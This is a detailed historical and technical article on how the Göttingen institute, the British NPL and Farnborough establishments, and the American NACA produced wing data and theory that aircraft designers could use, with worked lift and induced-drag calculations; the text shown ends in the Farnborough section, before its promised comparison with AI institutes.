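# Government aeronautical laboratories and research that designers could use: the NACA, Göttingen and Farnborough, with a comparison to government AI institutes

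## What were the government aeronautical laboratories, and what did designers need from them?

A government aeronautical laboratory is a publicly supported institution whose staff study how air acts on aircraft and pass their results to designers. The first developed in Europe in the decade after the Wright brothers' flight of December 1903, when armies were starting to buy flying machines and nobody could predict with much confidence how much a new wing would lift. Three national efforts stand out up to 1945: Ludwig Prandtl's institute at Göttingen in Germany, the British laboratories at Teddington and Farnborough, and the laboratory of the American National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) at Langley Field, Virginia. Aircraft firms came to design with the formulas, charts and tables these laboratories issued.

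### Three national systems

Göttingen came first. Prandtl became professor of technical physics at its university in 1904, and at his instigation an institute for testing models opened there in November 1907. Its early task was to find the best shape for an airship. In *The cradle of aeronautical research celebrates its 110 anniversary* (2017), the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which descends from the institute, calls it Germany's first state institute for aeronautical research. But Albert Zahm, an American physicist who toured Europe's laboratories in 1913, reported that it had begun as a private enterprise, with 20,000 marks from a society for the study of powered airships. *The Wind and Beyond* (Hansen, Taylor and colleagues, 2003) reprints his report. Prandtl held a public university post, and by 1914 a foundation in the Kaiser's name was about to share the costs. So the support was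 part private and part public, and the institute was not a government department. It was also tiny. By DLR's description, the 1908 building had a wind tunnel, a room for observing and a room for writing. In 1915 the War Ministry funded a large research centre, which took the name Aerodynamische Versuchsanstalt (AVA) after the war. People now commonly use "AVA" for the earlier institute as well.

In Britain the state paid for aeronautical research from the start. Richard Haldane, the war secretary, formed the Advisory Committee for Aeronautics in April 1909, a panel of a dozen or so experts under the physicist Lord Rayleigh, to work out aeronautical problems for the army and navy. According to Riddle's *Winds of change*, a short history of wind tunnels, the committee's research grew around the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) at Teddington and the Balloon Factory at Farnborough. The Balloon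 Factory later became the Royal Aircraft Factory and then the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), and its work on complete aeroplanes would draw it into a dispute with private builders. Zahm noticed that the committee would also run tests for private customers for a fee, but would not promise to keep the results secret.

The American system copied the British committee and had no laboratory for its first years. Congress created the NACA on 3 March 1915 through a rider to a naval spending bill. The act allowed for up to twelve unpaid members, seven of them from the army, the navy and three scientific agencies, and gave the committee $5,000 a year. Its duty was to direct the study of the problems of flight "with a view to their practical solution". It reported to the President and belonged to no department. *Engineer in Charge*, Hansen's (1987) history of the Langley laboratory, describes how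 slowly the laboratory was built. The army bought a marshy site in 1916, the war took the contractors' labour and materials, and an influenza epidemic killed 46 workers. When the laboratory was dedicated on 11 June 1920, it had eleven full-time staff, four of them professionals. Its first wind tunnel was essentially a replica of a ten-year-old British one. By 1958 the NACA had published more than 16,000 reports, according to Roland's (1985) count in *Model Research*.

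### Lift, drag and the stall

Engineers divide the force of moving air on a wing into lift, which acts at right angles to the oncoming air, and drag, which acts parallel to it. Both depend on the wing's cross-sectional shape, called the airfoil ("aerofoil" in British spelling) or wing section. They also depend on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the oncoming air and the chord, a straight line from the front edge of the section to the back. Most sections have camber, meaning that they arch upwards between the two edges. Horatio Phillips, an English experimenter, showed in 1884 that arched sections lift more than flat plates. Gustave Eiffel later found that the drop in pressure above a wing contributes more to lift than the rise in pressure below it.

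Tilting a wing to a steeper angle increases its lift only up to a point, because friction slows the air in a thin sheet next to the surface, called the boundary layer. Prandtl recognised that this layer decisively influences the flow around the whole object, an insight that the Wilhelm Exner Medal Foundation credits with enormous practical importance for flight. Over the rear part of the upper surface, the air has to move from low pressure towards higher pressure. Air farther out has enough momentum to do this, but the slowed air in the boundary layer has little extra, and tilting the wing more makes the pressure rise more steeply. At some angle the flow breaks away from the surface before it reaches the back edge, causing a stall, in which lift falls and drag rises. A wing produces its maximum lift at a given speed just before it stalls.

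To compare wings of different sizes at different speeds, engineers strip out everything except the shape and the angle. They write lift as

L = ½ ρ V² S C_L

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C_L the lift coefficient, a plain number. A drag coefficient works in the same way. If the coefficient is the same for a model and for an aircraft, then a measurement on the one predicts the force on the other.

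It was usually measured in a wind tunnel, a duct in which a fan drives air past a stationary model. The method works because only the relative motion of air and object matters. Francis Wenham, a British marine engineer, completed the first wind tunnel in 1871. It was a trunk twelve feet long and eighteen inches square, with a steam-driven fan. By 1914 the technique was delicate. Jerome Hunsaker, a US naval officer, set up a copy of an NPL tunnel and its British balance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model stood on a pivoted arm, and the observer hung weights on other arms until they held the model in position against the wind. The weights gave the force, and dividing the force by ½ ρ V² S gave the coefficient.

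There was a catch, however. A coefficient carries over from model to aircraft only if the air flows round both in the same pattern, and in the 1880s Osborne Reynolds, working with water in pipes at Manchester, had found the condition for that. It is that a certain ratio should match:

Re = ρ V d / μ

Here d is a length, such as the chord of the wing, and μ is the viscosity of the air, its internal friction. The Reynolds number measures the momentum of the flow relative to the friction in it. A wing with a chord of 2 metres flying at 23 metres per second has a Reynolds number of a little over three million. A one-twentieth-scale model in a tunnel at the same airspeed reaches about 160,000. The change in coefficients caused by this mismatch is called the scale effect. Correcting the mismatch by speed alone would require an airspeed of 460 metres per second, well above the speed of sound, where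 the flow changes character. Another way to raise the Reynolds number is to compress the air, which makes it denser, and the NACA did this in the 1920s.

### What one number does to a design

Consider an aircraft with a mass of 1,000 kilograms and 20 square metres of wing. Its weight is about 9,810 newtons, and in level flight the lift has to equal that. As the pilot slows down, the angle of attack must increase to keep the lift up, until the coefficient reaches its maximum and the aircraft can fly no slower. Suppose that the maximum is 1.5. With sea-level air at 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre, the stalling speed is

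V = √(2 × 9,810 / (1.225 × 20 × 1.5)) ≈ 23 m/s

or about 83 kilometres an hour. The pilot has to touch down near that speed, with some margin, and the length of field that the aircraft needs goes roughly with its square. The following figures show what happens if the wing's true maximum is something else. The last column ignores the extra weight of a larger wing.

| True maximum lift coefficient | Stalling speed with 20 m² of wing | Wing area needed to stall at 23.1 m/s |
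|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 21.1 m/s | 16.7 m² |
| 1.5 | 23.1 m/s | 20.0 m² |
| 1.47 | 23.3 m/s | 20.4 m² |
| 1.2 | 25.8 m/s | 25.0 m² |

A designer who trusts a maximum lift coefficient of 1.5 and gets 1.2 has built an aeroplane that lands 12 per cent faster than promised, with a quarter more energy to lose on the ground. If instead the tunnel gives 1.2 and the full-size wing would reach 1.5, the designer adds five square metres of wing that the aircraft does not need, and the extra weight and drag cost money on every flight.

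The third row of figures matters for judging the laboratories. Hunsaker estimated that coefficients from his tunnel were good to within 2 per cent, and an error of that size shifts the landing speed by only 1 per cent, which no pilot would notice. The main danger was therefore accurate measurement of the wrong flow, at a Reynolds number far below the aircraft's, rather than careless measurement.

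The Wrights had met the problem of bad coefficients in 1901, when their glider lifted much less than they expected from the published figures of Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel in their bicycle shop and measured more than 150 wing shapes in about two weeks. Hansen and colleagues trace the successful glider of 1902, and through it the aeroplane of 1903, to those measurements. But few builders had the patience or skill to do the same, and it made little sense for every firm to do it separately.

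### Research that a designer could use

The designer in the example lacks the outline of a wing section, its maximum lift coefficient, and some assurance that the coefficient holds at the size and speed of a real aircraft. With those, the designer could calculate the wing area in a line of arithmetic. Research is design-usable when it presents results in a form that lets a designer choose a shape or size without repeating the experiment or mastering the theory behind it.

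A theorem can be true and important and still fail that test. Before the First World War, Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia worked out mathematically how certain airfoils produce lift. Hansen explains that their work gave engineers a rough idea of how quickly lift grows with angle and of the wing's tendency to pitch nose-up or nose-down, but little else, and that the mathematics was too difficult for most engineers. Their theory treated air as frictionless. Without friction there is no boundary layer and therefore no stall, so the theory could not have produced the 1.5 in the example. Prandtl's later wing theory was more useful to designers because Göttingen reduced it to working formulas for a different quantity, the drag that comes with lift.

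A test of a single product is also of limited use to other designers, because measuring one shape gives no rule for choosing among others. When Hunsaker visited Göttingen in 1913, he learned that the shape of the Parseval airship and the arrangement of its fins and rudders came from model tests there. These tests helped Parseval, but a firm considering a different hull would have had to order its own.

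Hunsaker also heard that the institute had done considerable work on Zeppelin models and published none of it. He connected this with Count Zeppelin's position as an officer of the airship society that had paid for the building. Unpublished results may be excellent, but only the firm that has them can design with them. The case shows how a laboratory's source of money can affect who is able to use its results, and it suggests that the British committee's refusal to guarantee secrecy mattered to designers.

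Designers needed more from a wing section than high lift. In its first annual report, for 1915, the NACA called for better wing sections "of practical form". It wanted their dimensions to suit an economical structure, which in practice meant room inside for the spars, the beams that carry the load. It also wanted moderate travel of the centre of pressure, the point at which the lift effectively acts, because an aircraft is hard to balance if that point moves too much as the angle of attack changes. Finally, it wanted the sections to work efficiently up to a large angle of attack. These requirements conflict, and a designer can choose a compromise only by comparing the same set of figures for many sections, measured in the same way.

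### Wing design by cut and try

Nobody had such a set in the 1910s, and for much of the 1920s good designers worked without one. Grover Loening, an American builder of seaplanes, took the upper curve of a British section, the R.A.F. 15, and drew a new underside for it, a streamlined line with a reverse bend in the middle that enclosed the spars. The wing turned out so well that Loening chose not to have it tested anywhere, for fear that others would copy it. As a result, no one learned how good the section was, or why, and the next designer had to start from nothing.

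Colonel Virginius Clark of the US Army took a similar approach. For his Clark Y, one of the most popular sections of the decade, he took the thickness distribution of a Göttingen airfoil and laid it above a flat undersurface. He made the bottom flat so that workshops could rest a protractor against it when they made and serviced propellers, not for any aerodynamic reason. Hansen judges that cut and try succeeded for a few talented people but otherwise had too spotty a record.

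The laboratories' early data could mislead designers. By the end of the First World War the British, French and German laboratories had tested many wing sections, and their five or six best shapes, with close derivatives, accounted for nearly every wing in service. Nearly all of these were thin and strongly arched. Thick sections had looked poor because the small wind tunnels ran at perhaps a tenth of the Reynolds number of real flight, and in those conditions the flow broke away from them early. The Wrights' success with a slender wing also suggested that thin sections were better. Some German propeller designers even made blades of fabric, which centrifugal force stretched into shape.

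A thin wing has no room for a deep spar, so builders braced their aeroplanes with external struts, wires and cables, which added drag. In 1915 Hugo Junkers built an all-metal monoplane whose thick wings needed no external bracing. Hansen credits the design with removing that drag and raising the maximum lift, the opposite of what tests in small wind tunnels would have suggested. Anthony Fokker's thick-winged fighters followed. American engineers recognised the need to study such wings only after seeing what the German warplanes could do.

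In 1920 the NACA collected test results from the Allied countries and issued a digest of more than 200 airfoils, with drawings, performance curves and index charts that sorted the airfoils by their aerodynamic and structural properties. Designers wanted a reference in this form, but many of the curves were quite unreasonable. Hansen says this was because neither the people who ran the tests nor those who compiled the results really understood how an airfoil's shape affected its performance.

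## How did Göttingen turn wing theory into design rules?

The NACA's 1920 digest included no theory to check its curves against. By then, Ludwig Prandtl and his assistants at Göttingen had worked out part of such a theory. It covered how a wing's proportions affect its drag, which matters in every wing test. At the same lift, a long, narrow wing has less drag than a short, broad one with the same section, so figures from a stubby model are wrong for a slender wing. The Göttingen group expressed the difference as a formula that a designer could work on a slide rule.

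### From airship hulls to wings

The institute began as a three-year project. In May 1906 representatives of industry, politics and the military formed the airship society, and in December the Göttingen mathematician Felix Klein proposed that it pay for a station to test airship models. *Ludwig Prandtl and the growth of fluid mechanics in Germany* (Eckert, 2017) describes Klein's wish to bring applied science into a university that had left it to the technical colleges. *Rechnen, Messen, Führen* (Epple, 2002) names two of Klein's allies, Henry von Böttinger, a director of the Bayer dye works, and Friedrich Althoff, a senior Prussian official.

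The 1908 wind tunnel was a closed loop. A fan of about 30 horsepower drove air round a duct nearly two metres square, past the model and back to the fan, at up to about ten metres a second. The loop kept out draughts from the room and returned the air to the fan already moving, whereas the fan in an open tunnel must keep setting still air in motion.

Prandtl wanted the station to do more than rank airship hulls. Georg Fuhrmann, the assistant in charge of the tests, designed six shapes using a mathematical method that assumed air has no friction and also gave the pressure at every point on the hull. He then measured the pressures in the tunnel. Eckert reports that the measured and calculated pressures agreed closely around the front of the models, with discrepancies at the stern that varied with the shape. Prandtl's boundary-layer theory explained the discrepancies, since the flow breaks away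 near the stern much as it does from a stalling wing. For slender bodies, a frictionless calculation was therefore accurate nearly everywhere, and engineers knew where it was unreliable. Prandtl later relied on the same approximation for wings.

In 1912 a dispute with Gustave Eiffel exposed the limits of the small Göttingen tunnel, in an early case of scale effect. Eiffel's figures for the drag of a sphere differed so much from Göttingen's that Prandtl's group suspected him of dropping a factor of two. Eiffel repeated the tests and found that the drag coefficient falls suddenly above a critical speed, which the Göttingen tunnel could not reach. Prandtl's group fitted a nozzle to speed up their air and confirmed the result. Their explanation was that the boundary layer turns turbulent, draws in faster air and stays attached to the sphere for longer, leaving a smaller wake. In 1914 Prandtl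 produced the effect deliberately by putting a thin wire round the sphere.

With money from the War Ministry, the institute began operating a new wind tunnel in March 1917. It had ten times the power of the old one and blew air at up to 200 kilometres an hour through a test section two metres across. Prandtl told fellow mathematicians that the staff and students were working almost entirely for the army, often on jobs like reading the scales of balances. They tested hundreds of wing sections under war contracts, and the institute developed its wing theory alongside these measurements.

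German firms received results through the *Technische Berichte*, reports that the army's aircraft procurement office issued. The firms got design rules before the theory behind them was published. In May 1918 a manufacturer asked why certain results came without a citation, and Prandtl replied that the theory of the monoplane had so far been presented only in lectures and seminars.

### Why a finite wing pays for its lift

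Kutta and Joukowski had treated the wing as if it had no ends, and under their assumptions it has lift but no drag. A real wing has tips, which change the flow along the whole span.

A lifting wing has higher pressure below it than above, and the difference falls to zero at the tips. Air under the wing therefore drifts outwards, while air above it drifts inwards. The two streams meet at the trailing edge at the same speed but in slightly different directions, and they form a sheet of small vortices where they slide across each other. Prandtl calls this sheet a vortex ribbon in *Applications of Modern Hydrodynamics to Aeronautics*. The sheet rolls up into two large vortices far behind the aircraft.

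The same result follows from the rule that a vortex cannot end in the middle of a fluid. Engineers measure the strength of the flow round a wing section by its circulation, Γ, which is the sum of the air's speed along a closed path round the section, multiplied by distance. The lift on each metre of span is ρVΓ, so as lift drops from a maximum near the middle of the wing to zero at the tips, Γ must drop too. Wherever Γ falls along the span, a vortex equal in strength to the drop must stream back from the trailing edge.

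The trailing vortices push air downwards between them, including the air at the wing itself. This downward speed, the downwash w, at a point x′ along the span is

w(x′) = (1/4π) ∫ (dΓ/dx) dx / (x′ − x)

which adds up the vortices leaving every other point x, each with an influence that weakens with distance. The wing now meets air that is coming slightly downhill, at an angle of about w/V. Lift acts at right angles to the air that the wing actually meets, so it leans backwards by the same small angle. The backward part of the force, lift multiplied by w/V, is a drag. Prandtl's group first called it edge drag and then settled on "induced drag", because the mathematics resembles that of electric currents inducing effects in one another.

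Prandtl made bold simplifications to get a formula out of this. The theory replaces the wing with a single line across the direction of flight, the "lifting line". It assumes that the vortices run straight back without rolling up and that the lift is small. Prandtl considered it lucky that even the largest lifts of ordinary wings count as small for this purpose.

There was also a choice of which problem to attack. The natural one is to take a wing of known shape and find how its lift is spread along the span. Prandtl's group tried that first, and it took them longest: Albert Betz solved it for the plain rectangular wing only in 1919, after very great effort. It is far easier to assume a spread of lift and calculate the drag, provided that the assumption leads to a sensible downwash. After various attempts they found one that did. If the lift per metre, plotted along the span, traces half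 an ellipse, the downwash is the same at every point on the wing:

w = 2L / (πρVb²)

where L is the total lift and b the span. The integral disappears, and the induced drag is just L multiplied by w/V:

D = L² / (π q b²), with q = ½ρV²

Dividing by q and by the wing area S turns this into coefficients. The aspect ratio, AR, is the span squared divided by the area, which for a rectangular wing is simply span over chord. Then

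C_Di = C_L² / (π AR)

This design rule does not refer to the shape of the wing section, and a designer could use it without knowing about circulation.

### Munk's minimum

A formula for one convenient case would have been of limited use if other wings behaved very differently. Max Munk, one of Prandtl's assistants, proved in his 1919 Göttingen dissertation that the convenient case is also the best. The NACA translated the dissertation.

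In *The Minimum Induced Drag of Aerofoils*, Munk considers what happens when a designer moves a small piece of lift from one place on the span to another. Each piece adds drag in two ways, because the downwash of the other pieces acts on it and its own downwash acts on them. Munk shows that these two contributions are equal for pieces along a straight line, so each piece adds twice the drag that acts on it. If the downwash is stronger at one point than at another, shifting some lift to the point where it is weaker must lower the total drag. The drag is therefore lowest when the downwash is uniform. An elliptical lift distribution makes it uniform, so C_L²/(π AR) is the lowest induced drag coefficient that a single straight wing of that span can have for its lift and speed.

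By Prandtl's figures, the induced drag of a rectangular wing of ordinary aspect ratio exceeds the minimum by 5 per cent at most. As Prandtl points out, quantities change little near their minimum. Workshops could therefore keep building rectangular wings with almost no loss in performance, and designers could apply the elliptical formula to them with only a small error.

Most aircraft of the time were biplanes, and the group worked out rules for them too. Munk proved that sliding one wing forwards or backwards leaves the total induced drag unchanged, as long as the builder resets the wings' angles to keep the lift of each part the same. Prandtl calculated how much two wings, one above the other, interfere, and published a small table of the results in the wartime *Technische Berichte*. For two wings of equal span that share the load equally, with a gap between them of 15 per cent of the span,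 the table gives an interference factor of 0.561. The pair therefore has (1 + 0.561)/2, or 78 per cent, of the induced drag of a single wing with the same span and load. Designers could now estimate this saving by arithmetic, though the drag of a biplane's struts and wires could easily cancel it.

### One model test for many wings

A wing's total drag includes friction and some loss from air that breaks away from the surface, as well as the drag that the theory calculates. In 1913 Prandtl's group compared their calculated minimum drag with measurements, but their wing sections were so poor that they learned only that real drag was greater. In 1915 they tried again with good sections and plotted lift against drag, a graph that engineers call a polar. The measured curve ran parallel to the theoretical one over the whole useful range. They named the gap between the curves, which the theory did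 not cover, profile drag. At the same lift coefficient, it was almost identical on wings with the same section but different aspect ratios.

This finding made the formula valuable to a design office. If profile drag belongs to the section and induced drag to the aspect ratio, an engineer can take a measurement on one wing, subtract the induced drag of the model, and add that of the wing on the drawing board. The profile drag cancels out of the sum:

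C_D2 = C_D1 − (C_L²/π) (1/AR₁ − 1/AR₂)

The angle of attack needs a similar correction, because a longer wing sits in weaker downwash and reaches the same lift at a smaller angle. In radians,

α₂ = α₁ − (C_L/π) (1/AR₁ − 1/AR₂)

Suppose the model has an aspect ratio of 5 and the aircraft will have one of 8. At a lift coefficient of 1.0, the induced drag coefficient is 1/(5π), or 0.064, for the model and 1/(8π), or 0.040, for the aircraft. The designer subtracts 0.024 from the measured drag coefficient and about 1.4 degrees from the angle of attack.

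| Lift coefficient | Induced drag coefficient, aspect ratio 5 | Induced drag coefficient, aspect ratio 8 | Reduction in drag coefficient | Reduction in angle of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0040 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 | 0.3° |
| 0.50 | 0.0159 | 0.0099 | 0.0060 | 0.7° |
| 1.00 | 0.0637 | 0.0398 | 0.0239 | 1.4° |
| 1.25 | 0.0995 | 0.0622 | 0.0373 | 1.7° |

The aircraft of 1,000 kilograms and 20 square metres from the earlier example flies at 28 metres a second when its lift coefficient is 1.0. With an aspect ratio of 5, its span is 10 metres and its induced drag is about 625 newtons. With the same area and an aspect ratio of 8, the span grows to 12.6 metres and the induced drag falls to about 390 newtons. That saves about nine horsepower, which matters considerably in a climb. At high speed, where the lift coefficient is low, the gain nearly disappears, and a longer wing is heavier.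 Designers still had to choose, but they could calculate the trade-off before building anything.

The conversion also meant that a laboratory could cover twenty sections at six aspect ratios with 20 models instead of 120. Laboratories that used models of different proportions could now plot their results on the same graph.

The institute tested the conversion by measuring seven wings with aspect ratios from 1 to 7. Prandtl reproduces the test from the first volume of the institute's published results. The measured polars spread apart when plotted, as did the curves of lift against angle. The staff then used the two formulas to reduce every measurement to an aspect ratio of 5. The results for wings with ratios from 3 to 7 fell practically on one curve. Those for ratios of 1 and 2 did not, as expected, because a line is a poor approximation of such a short wing. Prandtl was more surprised that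 the approximation worked for a wing only three times as long as its chord.

All seven models came from one laboratory, so the test gives good evidence for converting results from one aspect ratio to another, but it doesn't show whether model results apply to a full-size aircraft. An aspect ratio of 8 is just outside the tested range, although the approximation should improve as wings get longer. An engineer who converted a Göttingen polar also carried over any scale effect in it, and still needed a measured value for the maximum lift coefficient.

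### The results volumes and the numbered sections

Prandtl published the theory in the proceedings of the Göttingen academy in 1918 and 1919, where few designers would have seen it. Prandtl and Betz reprinted the papers in *Vier Abhandlungen zur Hydrodynamik und Aerodynamik* (1927), explaining that the originals had been hard to get for anyone without a large scientific library nearby.

Engineers had a different series, the *Ergebnisse der Aerodynamischen Versuchsanstalt zu Göttingen* ("Results of the Göttingen Aerodynamic Research Institute"), whose four volumes appeared in 1921, 1923, 1927 and 1932. The first combined a summary of the wing theory with the wartime measurements, so a designer could look up both the curves of a wing section and the rule for adapting them to another wing. The first volume sold out within about two years, and the publisher reprinted it.

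Later volumes extended both the theory and the data. The second reprinted Prandtl's biplane calculations with a worked example, and added an experimental check of the conversion formulas for biplanes. It also included measurements of wings close to the ground, wings with slots, and the drag of cylinders and spheres. The third, *Ergebnisse der aerodynamischen Versuchsanstalt zu Göttingen, Lfg 3* (1927), had 166 pages and 149 figures. The fourth had 127 tables of numbers. Its subjects had changed as aircraft changed, and now included where to put a low wing on a fuselage, how to shape the joint between them, and how much a cut-out in the wing harmed performance. Theodore von Kármán, Prandtl's former student and by then a rival, regarded the series as the standard for practitioners. He was annoyed at the time because a German journal had credited Göttingen with a law of friction that he had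 published first, and he wanted the next volume to correct this.

Foreign engineers were using Göttingen's results by the early 1920s, despite a boycott of German science by the former Allies. The NACA published short versions of the wing theory in 1920. It also asked Prandtl for a detailed treatise on how to calculate the forces on wings and airship hulls, which it published in English. In it, Prandtl invites readers who have not studied hydrodynamics to take its theorems on trust until they have time for a textbook. Munk moved to the United States, where he proposed the NACA's pressurised tunnel and developed a theory of thin wing sections. Farnborough made contact with Göttingen in 1921. *Ergebnisse der Aerodynamischen Versuchsanstalt zu Gottingen. I. and II* (1926), a review in the journal of Britain's Royal Aeronautical Society, listed the volumes at 6.50 marks.

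Foreign designers copied the wing sections most directly. The institute numbered them in sequence, and Eckert calls the catalogue of "Göttingen profiles" an important tool for aeronautical engineers worldwide. Designers sometimes took only part of a profile. Virginius Clark reused the thickness distribution of section 398 (how the wing's depth varies from front to back) in the Clark Y.

Clark's borrowing also shows the limit of what Göttingen had achieved. Göttingen had a formula for the span of a wing, with a proof that it gave the minimum and a test of where it failed, but for the section it had only a catalogue. A section's Göttingen number recorded its place in the sequence and did not describe its shape, so a designer who wanted a section between two of those listed had no rule for predicting how it would behave.

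### Racing cars and cockchafers

The armistice nearly closed the institute, which by early 1918 was working only for the army and navy. The Treaty of Versailles then forbade Germany an air force and stopped aircraft production for a time, and Allied inspectors policed the ban. According to *Zwischen Weltkrieg, Versailler Vertrag und Wiederaufrüstung*, a history of the AVA up to 1933, supporters formed an association to prevent the closure. The same history reports that the E 4/20, a large monoplane that featured in the institute's work just after the war, was destroyed under the treaty. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society, Germany's main body for research outside the universities, took in the institute. It became the AVA in 1919 according to Eckert, but in May 1920 according to the longer history.

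The Göttingen staff also worked on problems outside aviation. In 1921 and 1922 they measured models of racing cars for Rumpler, Benz and Daimler, and worked on wind power, problems for the railways and a machine for making artificial rain. Later they worked on vacuum cleaners and the *Buckau*, a ship that sailed using rotating cylinders, and in 1926 they experimented with cockchafers. The 1932 volume of results covers wind pressure on buildings and gasholders and the performance of roof ventilators.

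This work kept the institute alive when inflation destroyed the value of its public grants. By 1923 the AVA had to earn nearly all its running costs from private orders. The orders allowed it to grow from 15 to 25 staff, but its own research fell far behind for a while, and the second results volume came out late. A laboratory that depends on contracts has to work on its customers' questions. Göttingen's famous general rules had come from an earlier period, when the army paid for hundreds of measurements and Prandtl could set some of the assistants to work on integrals.

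Money for longer-term work came back slowly. In 1925 the society set up a Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for fluid dynamics, joined to the AVA, with Prandtl as director of both and Betz as deputy in charge of the AVA. The Transport Ministry began to pay regular grants for aviation research, and in 1927 and 1928 it financed a tunnel for testing propellers. Propeller tips move at close to the speed of sound, and driving a large model that fast takes a lot of power. The AVA reduced the power needed by pumping air out of the tunnel. At a quarter of normal pressure, the model needs a quarter of the power. Lower pressure also reduces the Reynolds number, which the tunnel's designers accepted because the tips were moving so fast. In the accounts for 1931/32, which Epple reproduces, private sources supplied about 115,000 of a total of 397,000 marks, and the society itself supplied 126,000.

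The armed forces seem to have given up their ownership role at Göttingen but returned fairly soon as customers, some years before the Nazis took power. Epple describes the military authorities as withdrawing in the Weimar years, but the longer history includes navy orders between 1923 and 1925, studies of a torpedo aircraft and a bomber for the Heinkel company, and direct orders from the army and navy by the end of the decade.

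### Under the Air Ministry

Göttingen expanded quickly after 1933, as Hermann Göring's new Air Ministry approved buildings and staff in its first year. When Prandtl broke ground for a large wind tunnel in May 1934, he complained that earlier governments had cared little for aviation and said with satisfaction that for this ministry only the best was good enough. In 1937 the AVA left the Kaiser Wilhelm Society and came directly under the ministry, with Betz in charge, to do contract research for the military and industry. It had about 4 million marks for construction that year. Prandtl kept the smaller fluid-dynamics institute.

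The joint institute employed 88 people in 1932. When war broke out in 1939, the AVA alone had about 350 scientists, engineers and technicians, and nearly as many workers and office staff. It worked closely with aircraft firms and was closed to foreigners. Anyone could buy the institute's books in the 1920s, but it now produced results mainly for Germany's aircraft industry and armed forces.

According to Eckert, Prandtl wrote to Nazi officials in 1933 to protest against the dismissal of Jewish colleagues, but by 1937 he was praising National Socialism to an American acquaintance. From 1942 he chaired the four-man board that directed aeronautical research for the Air Ministry. Its projects included a giant wind tunnel in the Ötztal Alps, where the labourers were prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates.

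The British and American specialists who reached Göttingen in 1945 were astonished by how much the Germans had built and how advanced their research was, particularly on high-speed flight. The Allies dismantled the AVA and had its staff write reports on their wartime work. Ben Lockspeiser, of the British Ministry of Supply, remembered "quite a pilgrimage" of visitors from Farnborough, the universities and industry, who came to learn from the German researchers.

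## How did Britain divide research between Teddington and Farnborough?

At Göttingen, Prandtl directed both the theory and the wind tunnels. Britain divided the same work among a committee, a civilian laboratory and an army factory. For several years nobody settled whether the factory should mainly do research or design aeroplanes.

The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, announced the arrangement on 5 May 1909, according to Hansard (1909), the record of Parliament. The War Office and the Admiralty would each build airships, and the War Office would also provide aeroplanes. The NPL at Teddington would open a department to investigate the scientific problems continuously. Lord Rayleigh's Advisory Committee for Aeronautics would supervise the NPL's investigations and advise both services. According to *Aeronautical Research at the NPL*, the Treasury's first grant was £1,923 13s 5d for seven months,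 and all of it went to Teddington.

The committee had less power than its membership suggested. The National Archives' *Records of the Aeronautical Research Council and predecessors* describes a purely advisory body that could study only the problems others referred to it. Much of the programme therefore began with a question from a department that was building something. The Admiralty's airship designers asked for data for balancing the control surfaces of the R.38 class. The Air Board's technical staff asked which form of yawmeter, an instrument that shows how far the wind is blowing from one side, was most sensitive. Cranfield University keeps the reports that answered both requests.

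The NPL was ready for model work because Thomas Stanton, who ran its engineering department, had been measuring the force of wind on small models of bridges and roofs. He built a wind tunnel there in 1903. The Farnborough Air Sciences Museum's *National Physical Laboratory (NPL) Reports* says that Farnborough's first tunnel was a copy of an NPL one.

### The Royal Aircraft Factory

In the autumn of 1909, soon after Louis Blériot flew the Channel, the War Office raised its aviation budget from £6,000 to £36,000. History of War's *Royal Aircraft Factory (R.A.F.)* adds that the War Office put Mervyn O'Gorman, a mechanical engineer, in charge of the Balloon Factory. O'Gorman hired scientists and engineers, including F. M. Green from the Daimler motor company. Rood (2020), in *The Royal Aircraft Establishment Farnborough*, quotes Green's recollection that stress calculations and stability theory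 began to replace "inspired guesses". The staff designed airships, aeroplanes and engines. To help private builders, O'Gorman published the Factory's method for calculating wing stresses in the magazine *Flight* in October 1913.

The Factory's best-known aeroplane was the B.E.2c, a two-seater stable enough to be a good platform for observers and cameras. It was poorly armed, and in the autumn of 1915 the Royal Flying Corps asked for a two-seater that could defend itself. Until one arrived, the corps sent extra B.E.2cs as escorts. Weapons and Warfare names C. G. Grey, editor of *The Aeroplane*, among the critics who thought this only added to the losses. Grey had long opposed the Factory's existence.

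The Admiralty worked closely with private firms such as Short Brothers, which built seven of the seaplanes sent against the German base at Cuxhaven, whereas the army relied on Farnborough and formed no such partnerships before the war. According to the University of Southampton's *Waterloo warfare and wind tunnels* (2015), critics took the navy's Short and Sopwith aircraft as evidence that entrepreneurs were more innovative than state designers. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the army lost something by neglecting private firms, but weaker evidence against public design itself, since the army could have bought from both. Farnborough also had a conflict of interest, because a laboratory that designs aeroplanes competes for orders with the firms that need its results, and those firms have reason to hide their designs from it.

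Two inquiries followed in 1916. Sir Richard Burbidge chaired a three-man committee on the Factory's efficiency and management, which included Sir Charles Parsons, inventor of the modern steam turbine. It reported on 12 July, and Lord Curzon's Air Board sent the government its own views a week later, according to King's College London's catalogue entry for the *Printed report, 28 Jul 1916, of the findings of an enquiry*. The government acted along the lines of the Air Board's report. When an MP proposed moving the Factory to the Ministry of Munitions, which would have grouped it with weapons suppliers, the Air Board's spokesman refused. He said the Factory was "primarily and mainly an experimental establishment" and belonged with the officer who developed military aircraft (Hansard, 1916). Henry Fowler replaced O'Gorman that September.

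The other inquiry examined the whole Royal Flying Corps, and its final report gave a verdict on Farnborough's designs. Papers Past's *The Air Inquiry*, a newspaper article of March 1917, reprints long extracts. The inquiry judged the Factory by the B.E.2c with the Factory's own 90-horsepower engine, because the corps had used far more of this combination than of any other. It found in the Factory's favour for three reasons:

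- The only possible alternative engine of English design was the Green, and nobody had produced a satisfactory aeroplane for it.
- No private firm had offered an inherently stable machine.
- The B.E.2c was strong and aerodynamically sound, and its drawings were complete, so manufacturers entirely new to the trade could build it.

The inquiry concluded that the corps could not have done its work in France without the combination "for many critical months". It also noted that B.E.2c pilots had shot down three airships in flames in the autumn of 1916. It regretted that private firms had been slow to supply more powerful engines, though they knew before the war that the corps wanted them. Some of the praise was not impartial, because the inquiry adopted the words of Daimler's chief engineer, and the Factory's head of design had come from Daimler. But the argument about drawings does not depend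 on the engineer's testimony.

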